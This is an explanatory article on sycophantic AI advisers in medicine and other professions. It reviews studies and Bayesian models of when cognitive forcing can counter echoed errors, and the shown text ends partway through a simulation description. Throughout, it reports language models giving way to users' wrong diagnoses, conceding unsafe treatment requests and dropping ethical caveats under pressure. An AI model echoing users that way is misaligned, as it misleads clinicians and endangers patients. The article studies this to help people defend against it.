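# Can forcing users to think harder counter sycophantic AI in clinical and professional decisions?

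## Two ways an AI adviser can lead a professional into error

Physicians, lawyers, auditors and analysts now ask large language models questions at work. These models tend to agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy, a problem known as sycophancy. Researchers trace it in part to training that rewards answers people like. Users are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without checking it enough. Some remedies change how the user works instead of changing the model. A hospital or software designer makes the professional pause, name an alternative or write down an answer before deciding. Medicine used such steps, called cognitive forcing, long before chatbots. How well they protect against an adviser that agrees too readily depends on where the mistake starts.

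### One headache, two errors

*Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013), a review of ways to reduce bias in clinical reasoning, gives the example of a physician who mistakes a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed into the space around the brain, for a harmless headache, and the patient dies. An invented case based on that example illustrates both errors. A 45-year-old woman with a history of migraine comes to an emergency department with a severe headache that began suddenly on the stairs at work. She has a bleed, but if the physician diagnoses migraine, she goes home without a scan.

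Suppose the physician on duty has no firm view. She enters the history and examination findings into an AI tool, which lists migraine first. Without the tool, she would have worked through the possibilities and ordered the scan. Instead, she accepts the tool's confident but wrong answer.

Suppose a colleague sees the same patient and settles on migraine before he opens the tool. He types in the history, adds that he thinks this is her usual migraine, and asks whether the model agrees. This model would have put a haemorrhage first from the history alone, but with his opinion in the prompt it returns migraine and a paragraph of reasons. He takes this for an independent second opinion and discharges her. This is an echoed error, meaning a user's own mistake that the model repeats or supports.

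The two discharge notes might be identical.

### Agreement, echo and coincidence

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) calls a model's agreement with a user's claim genuine if the claim is correct and sycophantic if it is wrong. It counts only cases where the model gives the correct answer under a neutral prompt. This condition separates sycophancy from ignorance, since a model that wrongly answers "migraine" whatever the user says isn't being sycophantic. A physician who asks because he doesn't know the correct answer can't tell the two kinds of agreement apart, because he sees only his own claim and the model's answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues could distinguish them almost perfectly from the activity in a model's middle layers, but users don't see that activity.

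A researcher can test for sycophancy from a model's answers alone by asking each question twice, once plainly and once with a user's wrong belief added, as in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Questions that the model gets wrong both times cancel out, and the remaining difference is due to the user's belief. In the headache case, the physician would have to submit the history with and without the sentence about migraine, which a busy physician will rarely do.

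Other papers define sycophancy more loosely. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates substantive sycophancy, where the model's judgement shifts with the user's, from social sycophancy, such as praise and validation, which can leave its judgement unchanged. The headache case involves the substantive kind. A model can also adopt a user's view without saying that it agrees. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) describe "content steering", in which a clinician's diagnoses and plans reappear in the model's later output as though the model had reached them independently. They gave 21 model variants 61 published hospital cases, first alone and then with the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the right diagnosis. With that reasoning included, 14 of the 21 listed the right diagnosis significantly less often,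 although the instructions told them to do their own analysis. Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, a small study of dementia care, concludes that a recommendation's match with an expectation already in the prompt is no evidence of its quality.

Automation bias has a longer history, mostly in aviation, and more consistent definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Overreliance is the behaviour of accepting AI advice when it is wrong, and researchers usually measure it as the share of wrong suggestions followed. In one experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell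 from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

Some of the usual measures of reliance miss echoed errors altogether. One counts how often a person who was right switches to the AI's wrong answer; a physician who was wrong from the start can never enter that count. Another, the weight of advice, applies to numerical estimates. It divides the distance a person moved after seeing the advice by the distance between the advice and the person's first estimate:

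weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stuck on Suggestions* that the measure is undefined when the advice matches the person's first estimate, because the denominator is then zero.

Rosenbacke (2025), in a doctoral thesis on physicians and AI, offers a better scheme. A "false conflict" error occurs when a physician who was right gives way to an AI that is wrong. A "false confirmation" error occurs when the physician and the AI agree on a wrong answer. Rosenbacke argues that earlier researchers largely ignored both errors and concentrated on physicians who reject correct advice. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, extended the scheme to every combination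 of right and wrong answers from physician and AI, and applied it to data from 109 physicians. The physicians had classified skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles, first alone and later with an AI's suggestion and explanation.

| | Physician right at first | Physician wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 795 kept the diagnosis, 58 changed it | 199 changed the diagnosis, 160 kept it |
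| **AI wrong** | 82 kept the diagnosis, 64 changed it | 19 changed the diagnosis, 131 kept it |

When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct diagnosis (false conflict), physicians abandoned that diagnosis in 64 of 146 cases (44%). When physician and AI were both wrong (false confirmation), physicians kept the mistaken diagnosis in 131 of 150 cases (87%). False confirmation left about twice as many wrong final diagnoses as false conflict.

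But this AI had never seen the physicians' opinions, so none of those 150 double errors came from sycophancy. A sycophantic model would add to them by agreeing with physicians who were wrong in cases where it would otherwise have been right. In the table, physicians corrected themselves in 55% of the cases where a correct AI contradicted them, and in 13% of the cases where the AI shared their mistake. This suggests that they would correct many fewer errors if the AI stopped contradicting them. However, part of the gap may exist because the lesions that fooled both were harder, and it is not known whether physicians respond to a chatbot's paragraph as they do to an image classifier.

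False confirmation is much more common in some tasks than in others. It accounts for just under a third of all final errors in the skin-lesion data. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on recurring ear infections in which it accounted for two thirds, and almost no physician revised a wrong diagnosis once the AI had confirmed it.

Some evidence also suggests that the same working conditions affect the two errors differently. The two papers led by Rosbach analyse a single experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in image patches, alone and then with an AI's estimate, half of the time under time pressure. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI and made the harm from wrong advice more severe, but not more frequent. However, it weakened the link between the AI's estimate being similar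 to an expert's own flawed one and the expert accepting it. If these results hold up, telling people to take their time would help against wrong advice but do little against false confirmation. This evidence is only tentative because it comes from one task and 28 people.

Official guidance has started to name both risks. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias, which it describes as over-relying on a system's output. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) lists confirmation bias separately, noting that clinicians may check an output less thoroughly if it reinforces what they already suspect.

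### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is a required step that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person reason deliberately before deciding. The idea comes from emergency medicine, where Croskerry argued in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) that most diagnostic errors are errors of thinking, and that clinicians can learn to prevent them by monitoring their own reasoning. The later review by Croskerry and colleagues ranks such steps by how forceful they are. The strongest are physical constraints, such as removing concentrated potassium from hospital wards so that nobody can give it by mistake. Fixed rules ("if this, then that") are weaker, and encouragement is the weakest.

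The psychology behind it is dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, effortful kind (System 2). Fast thinking matches patterns. A known migraine sufferer with a headache probably has a migraine, and an experienced physician gets there in seconds, usually correctly. Slow thinking asks whether this headache differs from the earlier ones. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the theory to AI advice. In their account people seldom weigh each recommendation. They form a general impression of whether the AI is worth following and then act on it, and a forced step is supposed to break that habit. (Whether slower thinking reduces diagnostic error at all is in dispute: Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, found consistent benefits, while *Review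 of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports mixed ones.)

This account is a fairly good fit for the physician who accepted wrong advice. She did not reason, and a step that made her reason might have saved the patient. It fits her colleague less well, because he may have already thought hard about the case. If a rule now makes him think about it again, he will weigh the model's agreement as evidence, although it is only a copy of his own opinion.

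The usual forms of forcing differ a good deal on this point.

Committing first means recording one's own answer before seeing the AI's. It could help the undecided physician a lot. If she has written "possible bleed, needs a scan" and the tool answers migraine, she has to resolve the contradiction. Writing down an answer changes nothing for her colleague, who has already settled on migraine, and if the software passes that answer to the model, it gives the model an opinion to echo. *AI and XAI Second Opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) recommends committing first, together with reminders about false confirmation and a critical reading of the AI's explanations. The recommendation makes sense only if the recorded answer stays out of the prompt.

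A diagnostic timeout is a planned pause in which the clinician re-examines the working diagnosis before acting on it. It gives both physicians another chance to catch the error. But the physician whose diagnosis the model supported starts the pause more confident than he was before consulting the model, and he can draw on the model's reasons.

The forced alternative, a requirement to name at least one other explanation before settling on the first, looks more promising because it does not depend on the user and model disagreeing. Emergency physicians already follow a similar rule, which is to exclude the worst case first. For a sudden headache, that is a bleed. The method is weaker if the physician names a bleed and then asks the model how likely it is in the same conversation, because the conversation already contains his preferred diagnosis, which may bias the answer.

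A checklist's effect depends on its items. *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology* describes one called DECLARE (Differential, Examine, Consider, List, Assess, Review, Evaluate), which takes the clinician through other diagnoses and the evidence for and against them. An item on whether the headache began suddenly would catch the bleed regardless of where the mistake came from, but one on whether the AI agrees would make an echoed error worse.

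The most direct remedy for an echo is a blind second opinion, an AI assessment produced without access to the user's view, so that the model has nothing to repeat. Croskerry and colleagues mention emergency physicians who apply the same principle by not reading the nurse's notes until they have seen the patient. In the headache case, a blind second opinion would have given the second physician the answer he needed. It would not have helped the first physician, because she had no opinion to hide and the model was wrong anyway.

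Blinding the model to clinicians' opinions is also difficult because the patient record may contain them. In *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record*, a pilot study of whether orders for blood cultures were appropriate, AI agents that read patient records tended to agree with the care team even under neutral prompts. If a triage note contains "known migraine, usual headache", the model can follow that opinion even if the physician doesn't state one.

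Both errors can also occur outside medicine. Suppose an auditor finds that a client's sales jumped in the last week of the year, and the real cause is that the client booked January's sales early. If she gives a chatbot the ledger without comment, it may wrongly answer that the pattern is seasonal, and she may accept that. If she instead writes that the jump must come from a new distributor and asks whether that is plausible, the chatbot may repeat her theory with supporting arguments. Both she and the model would need the rule stated in *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026), a paper on diagnosing technical faults, that a user's unverified explanation is a possible cause to investigate and not evidence for that cause.

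### What would count as success

A forced step works if it reduces the number of wrong final decisions, but many experiments cannot show this for both errors. If researchers write the AI's suggestions in advance, participants can follow wrong advice, so the experiment measures overreliance. A suggestion may also happen to match a participant's mistake, but the adviser cannot adapt to what the participant believes. An experiment provides little evidence about echoed errors unless the model can receive the user's view.

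The step also must not make users reject good advice. In the skin-lesion data of Wies and colleagues, the largest group of final errors, 160 cases, came from physicians who kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was correct. Suppose a forced step had prevented all 64 cases in which physicians gave up a correct diagnosis, but had also made them reject a third of the 199 corrections they accepted. The step would then have caused about 66 new errors, slightly more than it prevented.

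Making users think harder also takes time. Two minutes for each of thirty patients takes an hour out of a shift, and staff who find a step unbearable will click through it.

Attitudes are a poor substitute for any of these measures. Participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so choosing by satisfaction survey would have meant choosing the wrong design. Confidence can also mislead. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study in which general practitioners judged skin lesions with a fictitious AI, wrong advice lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and raised the doctors' confidence by 5.7. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the field, reports that trust scores predict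 whether clinicians accept advice, but that the same clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. A course that makes physicians warier of AI may only make them reject more advice, whether right or wrong, except perhaps advice that agrees with them.

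## Tests of models alone: how often clinical AI gives way to the user

An echoed error can occur only if a model drops, or never states, an answer it would otherwise have got right. To measure how often that happens without human participants, researchers script a user who holds a wrong view, run the script on many models and count the wrong answers. In some scripts the user states the wrong view in the first message, as the second physician did when he typed that he thought this was her usual migraine. In others the user objects after the model has answered. The difference matters for any remedy aimed at users, because a physician who objects has at least seen the right diagnosis, while one who opens with his own view may never see it.

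### Patients who press for treatment

In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated emergency consultations in which one language model played the patient and another the doctor. The patient model asked for something that guidelines advise against: a CT scan for an ordinary migraine, antibiotics for viral sinusitis or opioids for a strained back. It repeated the request over ten exchanges, using one of five tactics, such as fear or an alleged journal article. The doctor model's instructions included the relevant guideline. A panel of three models, one of which had also played the patient, judged whether the doctor gave in. Two physicians rated 95 of the conversations and agreed with the panel almost perfectly on that point.

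The final version covers 1,425 consultations with 19 models, run in October 2025. The doctor models agreed to the scan in 44.0% of cases, to antibiotics in 37.9% and to opioids in 27.2%. In an earlier version, with 20 models and 1,875 consultations, Peng and colleagues reported 38.8% for imaging and 25.0% for opioids. Results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini never gave in, and Mistral Medium 3.1 always did. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids and antibiotics but ordered the scan in 52% of the headache cases. The choice of tactic made no detectable difference, although the experiment was too small to detect a gap of less than about 15 percentage points.

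All of this pressure came from patients, and a patient who demands a scan is in a different position from a physician who asks whether his diagnosis is right. Giving way to that patient also means an unnecessary scan, whereas in the headache case it means a missed one. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, August 2026) tested 20 models on 600 scripted dialogues, and the models did worst with patients who play down warning signs and resist seeking care. Across all the dialogues, the share of answers that supported the patient's unsafe belief rose from 5.9% at the first message to 75.7% at the fifth. GPT-5.4-Mini supported it in 21.9% of all its answers and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 66.1%. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes a 2025 experiment in which some models complied with every illogical drug request.

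### Agreement or instability

Some models change their answers whenever the wording of a question changes, so a model that changes its answer after a wrong suggestion may not be deferring to the user. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, tried to subtract this instability. They took multiple-choice medical questions that a model had answered correctly and asked each one again once for every wrong option, adding that the user thought that option was correct.

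Suppose a model starts with 100 correct answers to questions with four options. That makes 300 prompts with a wrong suggestion. The model adopts the suggestion in 60 of them, moves to some other wrong answer in 10, and stays correct in 230. The raw sycophancy score is 60/300, or 0.20. The 10 erratic moves can't be agreement, because nobody suggested those answers. If a wavering model is equally likely to land on any of the three wrong options, then 10 landings on the two unsuggested ones imply about 5 accidental landings on the suggested one. The Adjusted Sycophancy Score removes these accidents. With n options per question:

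confusability = (n − 1)/(n − 2) × (erratic moves / all moves away from the correct answer)

adjusted score = raw score − confusability/(n − 1), with a minimum of 0

In the example, confusability is 3/2 × 10/70, or about 0.21, and the adjusted score is 0.20 − 0.07 = 0.13. As printed, the formula seems to subtract too much, because it divides the erratic moves by the 70 changed answers, while the raw score is a share of all 300 prompts. Five accidental changes in 300 prompts would justify subtracting only about 0.02. This hardly matters for large models, which made few erratic moves, but it makes the smallest ones look less sycophantic than they are.

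The January 2026 results show some benefit from model size. In the Qwen 3 family, the adjusted score was between 0.24 and 0.30 for models with up to 8 billion parameters and fell to 0.10 at 14 billion. In the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

Much of that benefit disappeared when the user added that he was a medical expert. The score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.10 to 0.42, DeepSeek V3.1's from 0.04 to 0.27, and Mistral Large 3's from 0.10 to 0.31. GPT-4o's rose only from 0.03 to 0.06. The paper reports GPT-5.2's score with the expert claim inconsistently, as 0.17 in the main table but at or below 0.05 in the text.

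Christophe and colleagues also report that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are especially vulnerable to an expert's wrong suggestion because they use those steps to justify it. The evidence is weak, because their detailed table lists identical scores for the "Thinking" models with and without the expert claim, which contradicts the collapse described in the text. Other researchers found reasoning helpful, at least in some models. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept its correct answers under pressure far more often than DeepSeek-V3.2 did. Joy and Farhan switched reasoning on in four models; three held out longer before their first unsafe answer, and the fourth gave way sooner.

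### When the user claims to be a clinician

For echoed errors, pressure from professionals is more relevant than pressure from patients. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, August 2026) reports 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models, in which a user presented as a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson made a false medical claim. When the user objected to a correct answer, the models gave way 9.0% of the time to physicians and 5.1% of the time to laypeople. After adjustment for differences between questions and models, claiming to be a physician multiplied the odds that a model gave way by 2.62.

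Xiao and colleagues (May 2026) found a much larger effect in GPT-4o. Over three turns, the model dropped 16.2% of its correct answers when the user just kept asking it to check, and 96.2% when a simulated chief of medicine overruled it.

Results differ between tests. Hazare, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge*, challenged five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, over treatment decisions in 200 vignettes (written patient cases). In these May 2026 results, only 7.1% of responses were sycophantic. The models gave way more to users in vulnerable roles than to authorities, and most to medical students, at 19.3%. Ping and colleagues found that medical students had almost as much influence as physicians, so seniority alone doesn't explain which users models give way to.

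Where the user's expertise is stated also seems to matter. When Christophe and colleagues moved this information from the user's message to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a software maker writes), most of the damage disappeared. It may therefore be safer for hospital software to state in advance that the model assists physicians than for a physician to state his credentials while arguing for a diagnosis. That change is easy to make, but it leaves the wrong suggestion in the conversation.

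The prompts in Kolb's dementia-care study (April 2026) are closer to how a professional might write. They concern fake bus stops, which some nursing homes install so that agitated residents sit down and wait instead of trying to leave. Critics consider them a deception. Kolb wrote five prompts, ranging from a neutral question to a request from an experienced ward manager whose team had already agreed, and put each to four models five times, giving 100 responses. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 7 on criteria such as whether it named the deception and required an assessment of the individual resident.

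| Prompt | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Nurse asks for arguments on both sides | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Nurse has heard that it works | 6.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Nurse asks whether to introduce it | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Ward manager asks for help introducing it | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Kolb attributes the decline in these scores to growing social pressure, but most of the drop comes at the last prompt, which also changes the task. The ward manager now asks how to carry out the plan, not whether it is a good one, so a model could leave out the ethics because it was answering a practical question. The omission is just as bad for the resident, and professionals often do come to a chatbot with the decision already made. Another limitation is that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was one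 of the four models tested.

### Why clear questions were easier to overturn

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, followed ten models through four objections of increasing force: mild confusion, a repeated misconception, a personal anecdote and open doubt about the AI. They ran the models between November 2025 and February 2026. Their measure, Resistance, is the share of cases in which the model has not yet changed its first answer:

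Resistance(t) = cases with no change up to objection t / all cases

Earlier researchers usually reported the average turn at which a model first changed its answer. Resistance also shows which objection led the model to change it. On 897 diagnostic cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash still had a Resistance of 94.2% after the fourth objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell to 44.1% after the first, in which the user only expressed some confusion, and ended at 16.1%.

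Kim and colleagues also asked the same models 1,000 factual questions about research abstracts, to be answered yes, no or maybe. Nearly all the models did worse on these than on the diagnostic cases. GPT-5's Final Resistance fell from 83.3% to 17.4%. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because each objection to a one-word answer attacks one of only three possible positions, whereas a model that has written out a diagnosis can qualify and defend it. The scoring may also have contributed, because a move from "yes" to "maybe" counted as a change, but a new diagnosis counted only if it contradicted the original.

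On the factual questions, most models also abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its correct answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. This weakens the case for advising users to challenge the AI and see whether it keeps its answer. A physician who routinely asked a model like this "are you sure?" would lose a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones.

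Four models appear in both this experiment and the patient simulations of Peng and colleagues, and their rankings are almost reversed.

| Model | Gave the patient the unsuitable treatment (Peng and colleagues) | Changed its diagnosis (Kim and colleagues) | Changed its factual answer (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.3% | 16.7% | 82.6% |
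| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 8.1% | 64.6% |

The two tests used different conditions. Peng and colleagues gave the models a written guideline to follow, while Kim and colleagues did not, and they ran the Claude models without extended thinking and with a tight limit on answer length. Even so, a hospital that used one test to choose a model could easily have picked the worst performer on the other.

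### Models of late 2026

Most of the models above have been superseded. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026) has the newest results. It tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which the two most widely used chat assistants offered for free. A simulated patient described a case, received a ranked list of diagnoses and then insisted on a wrong one for three turns without reporting new symptoms. On average, the models moved the wrong diagnosis to the top of their list in 23.2% of conversations.

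Models adopted the patient's mistaken belief more often when it was a plausible alternative to the right diagnosis, in 32.1% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%, compared with 0% and 2.8% when the disease was invented. Clinicians' mistakes are usually plausible, such as confusing migraine and haemorrhage, so the higher figures are the better guide to how often a model would echo a clinician's error.

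Adoption rates also understate how often the answers changed. When the patient pressed for a plausible alternative, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 41.5%, often to something neither side had proposed. Manoranjan and colleagues included two control patients, one who only asked a neutral question and one who disagreed without naming a disease. The neutral question let them observe instability directly, which is more convincing than estimating it with a formula. After only neutral questions, GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned 19.5% of the diagnoses it had rated most certain, so some of its changes weren't deference. Disagreement that named no disease changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average across the nine models.

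On exam-style cases, each of the two newest models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy after three turns of pressure towards a plausible alternative. Manoranjan and colleagues had switched off the models' thinking modes, and paid versions may do better. The newer models were the least sycophantic in this experiment, but it didn't include their predecessors, so it can't show how much the newer models had improved.

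### From a model's answer to a professional's decision

None of these experiments shows whether a professional would be misled, because no professional used the answers to make a decision. Peng and colleagues deliberately left out a supervising clinician to isolate the model's behaviour. A physician who sees a chatbot change its diagnosis from haemorrhage to migraine after one objection might become suspicious of it or feel vindicated.

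The scripts also determine when the user speaks up. Ping and colleagues found that models gave way in 6.99% of trials when the user objected to a correct answer, and in 2.53% when the user made the false claim in the first message. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because only the trials with an objection were limited to questions the model had first answered correctly. The failure was rarer when the claim came first, but it may be harder for a user to catch, because there is no earlier answer to compare with.

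In nearly all these trials the user is wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, yet it would be useless to a physician who had noticed something it had missed. The number of clinicians' errors that a model reinforces in a clinic depends on how often clinicians start with a wrong diagnosis, how often they reveal it to the model, how often the model supports it, and how often they act on that support. Tests of models alone estimate only how often the model supports a wrong diagnosis, and their estimates range from almost never to almost always, depending on the model and the script.

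## Formal models: what a user who knows about sycophancy can and cannot correct

A physician who knows that her AI tool tends to agree can give its agreement less weight. Several mathematical models of belief partly address how much this helps. They replace the physician with an ideal reasoner who never gets tired and revises every probability by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on new evidence. If even this reasoner can't correct a problem by thinking, a checklist or a diagnostic timeout probably won't correct it either, unless it brings in evidence from another source.

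### An illustration with two diagnoses

The numbers in this example are invented. A patient has one of two conditions, and the physician gives the first a probability of 60%. With probability s, an AI simply agrees with her. Otherwise, it judges the case independently and names the right condition 80% of the time. She states her diagnosis, and the AI agrees.

Her confidence should rise according to how much likelier agreement is when she is right than when she is wrong. If she is right, the AI agrees with probability s + 0.8(1 − s), because it either agrees automatically or judges the case and gets it right. If she is wrong, it agrees with probability s + 0.2(1 − s). Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on her diagnosis by the ratio of the two:

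new odds = old odds × (s + 0.8(1 − s)) / (s + 0.2(1 − s))

Her old odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the AI is always independent (s = 0), the ratio is 4 and her confidence should rise to 86%. If it agrees automatically half the time, the ratio is 1.5 and she should be 69% confident. If it always agrees, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 60%.

A naive physician assumes that s is 0 and ends up 86% confident every time. One who knows s calculates the correct figure, so she is not overconfident. But she still misses the objections that the AI didn't make. When her diagnosis is wrong, the AI objects with probability 0.8(1 − s), so at s = 0.5 it makes half as many objections as it would at s = 0. The table follows 100 such patients, 40 of whom she has misdiagnosed.

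| Probability of automatic agreement (s) | Correct confidence after agreement | Wrong diagnoses the AI objects to | Wrong final diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 32 of 40 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 29 of 40 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16 of 40 | 30 |
| 1 | 60% | 0 of 40 | 40 |

The last column assumes that she changes her diagnosis whenever the AI objects. She should, because an objection lowers her confidence from 60% to 27%. The drop is the same at any s below 1, because automatic agreement never produces an objection.

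At s = 0.5, the naive and the informed physician make the same 30 errors, and the informed one is only less confident. The AI withholds 16 correct warnings and 6 false alarms that an independent AI would have given, which adds a net 10 errors. Discounting its agreement removes none of them. The AI is still worth consulting, since the physician would make 40 errors without it. This fits *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which found that advice from a measurably sycophantic AI still moved people away from their initial leanings on average.

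Discounting can help indirectly, if it makes her look for other evidence. Suppose she orders a further test whenever she is less than 80% sure. At s = 0.5, the AI supports her diagnosis for 78 of the 100 patients, and 24 of those diagnoses are wrong. The naive physician, at 86%, tests none of the 78. The informed physician, at 69%, tests them all, and a perfect test finds all 24 errors. The price is 54 tests on patients whom she had diagnosed correctly. (Both physicians test the other 22 patients, because an objection leaves them only 73% sure of the second condition.)

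An AI can reasonably move somewhat towards the user's view. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophantic shifts from rational responses to what a user says. If a physician is right 60% of the time, her diagnosis gives the AI some evidence. But if the AI's own reading of the case gave the other condition an 80% probability, her opinion should lower that only to 73%, and the AI should still object.

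### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

When a chatbot agrees with a user, it usually gives reasons and examples, which look like new evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out what happens if the chatbot picks its examples to fit the user's hypothesis.

In this analysis, the user has seen some data and is considering several explanations. She names one to the chatbot, choosing each with a probability equal to her belief in it. An impartial chatbot ignores her choice and replies with an example from the world. After enough examples, she settles on the true explanation, provided it is among those she is considering. A sycophantic chatbot replies with an example of the kind predicted by the explanation she named, and she updates her beliefs as if the example came from the world.

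Batista and Griffiths prove that these replies leave her belief where it was, on average. If h is any explanation, d₀ the data she started with and d₁ the chatbot's example, then

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The average covers all the explanations she might name and all the examples she might get in return. The equation holds because, when a user guesses in proportion to her beliefs and the chatbot illustrates her guess, each example appears exactly as often as she already expected, whatever the truth is.

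In the earlier example, the physician gives the first condition a 60% probability and names it 60% of the time, and the chatbot's example fits whichever condition she named with probability 0.8. She therefore sees an example that favours the first condition 56% of the time, which raises her belief in that condition to 86%, and one that favours the second 44% of the time, which lowers it to 27%. Her average belief is still 60%. If the examples had come from a patient with the second condition, her average belief would have fallen to 39%.

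Within a single conversation, however, the user's confidence in an explanation approaches certainty as the chatbot supplies one example of it after another, even though only her first data support it. The assumption that she guesses in proportion to her beliefs also understates the chatbot's effect on her confidence, because a physician normally states her leading diagnosis. If she always states it, one example raises her average belief in it from 60% to 74%, whether or not it is correct.

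Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence of numbers, stated their guess at the rule behind it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The first sequence was always 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a narrower guess, such as even numbers that increase by two, fits 2-4-6 just as well. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 presented the later sequences under one of five sets of instructions.

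| Condition | What the AI presented | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Sequences that broke the participant's guess but fitted the rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Its own choice, with instructions to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Sequences that fitted both the guess and the rule | 8.4% |
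| Default | Its own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

Confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming condition and by 5.4 with the default model. It fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming sequences and by 56.8 in the group given random sequences, which did best.

The fivefold gap between random sequences and the default model is the most reliable result. The gap between disconfirming and confirming sequences could be due to chance, and the gap between disconfirming sequences and the default model was barely significant on a one-sided test. Participants also dropped out at different rates, with 16.1% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. Participants given the agreeable prompt did no worse than those given the default model, which suggests that flattery matters less than the choice of examples. The task was a five-minute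 puzzle with nothing at stake, and in every condition most participants failed it.

The disconfirming condition resembles a forced alternative, with the advantage that participants were given a counterexample and didn't have to imagine one. Even so, they found the rule only half as often as people who saw random sequences. One possible reason is that a counterexample to one guess can still fit a similar wrong guess. If someone thinks the numbers increase by two, the AI might show 2-8-14, which still fits a rule that they increase by equal steps. A random sequence such as 14-2-8 rules out both guesses.

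A physician who must name an alternative to migraine could likewise name tension headache, reject it and be no closer to finding the bleed. A forced alternative is more useful if it leads to a test whose result doesn't depend on what she suspects, such as a scan. Asking the same chatbot about the alternative is a poor substitute. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a simulation in which many AI reports derive from one piece of evidence. Combining them as if they were independent made the conclusions rapidly worse as the number of reports grew. The simulation assumed this dependence, so it shows how large the error can get, but not how often real AI systems cause it.

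### A hundred rounds of agreement

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations. They wanted to explain why some people become certain of outlandish beliefs after talking to a chatbot for weeks, but their model fits any yes-or-no question. One of their examples is whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

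1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each is weak evidence and points towards the truth with probability 3/5.
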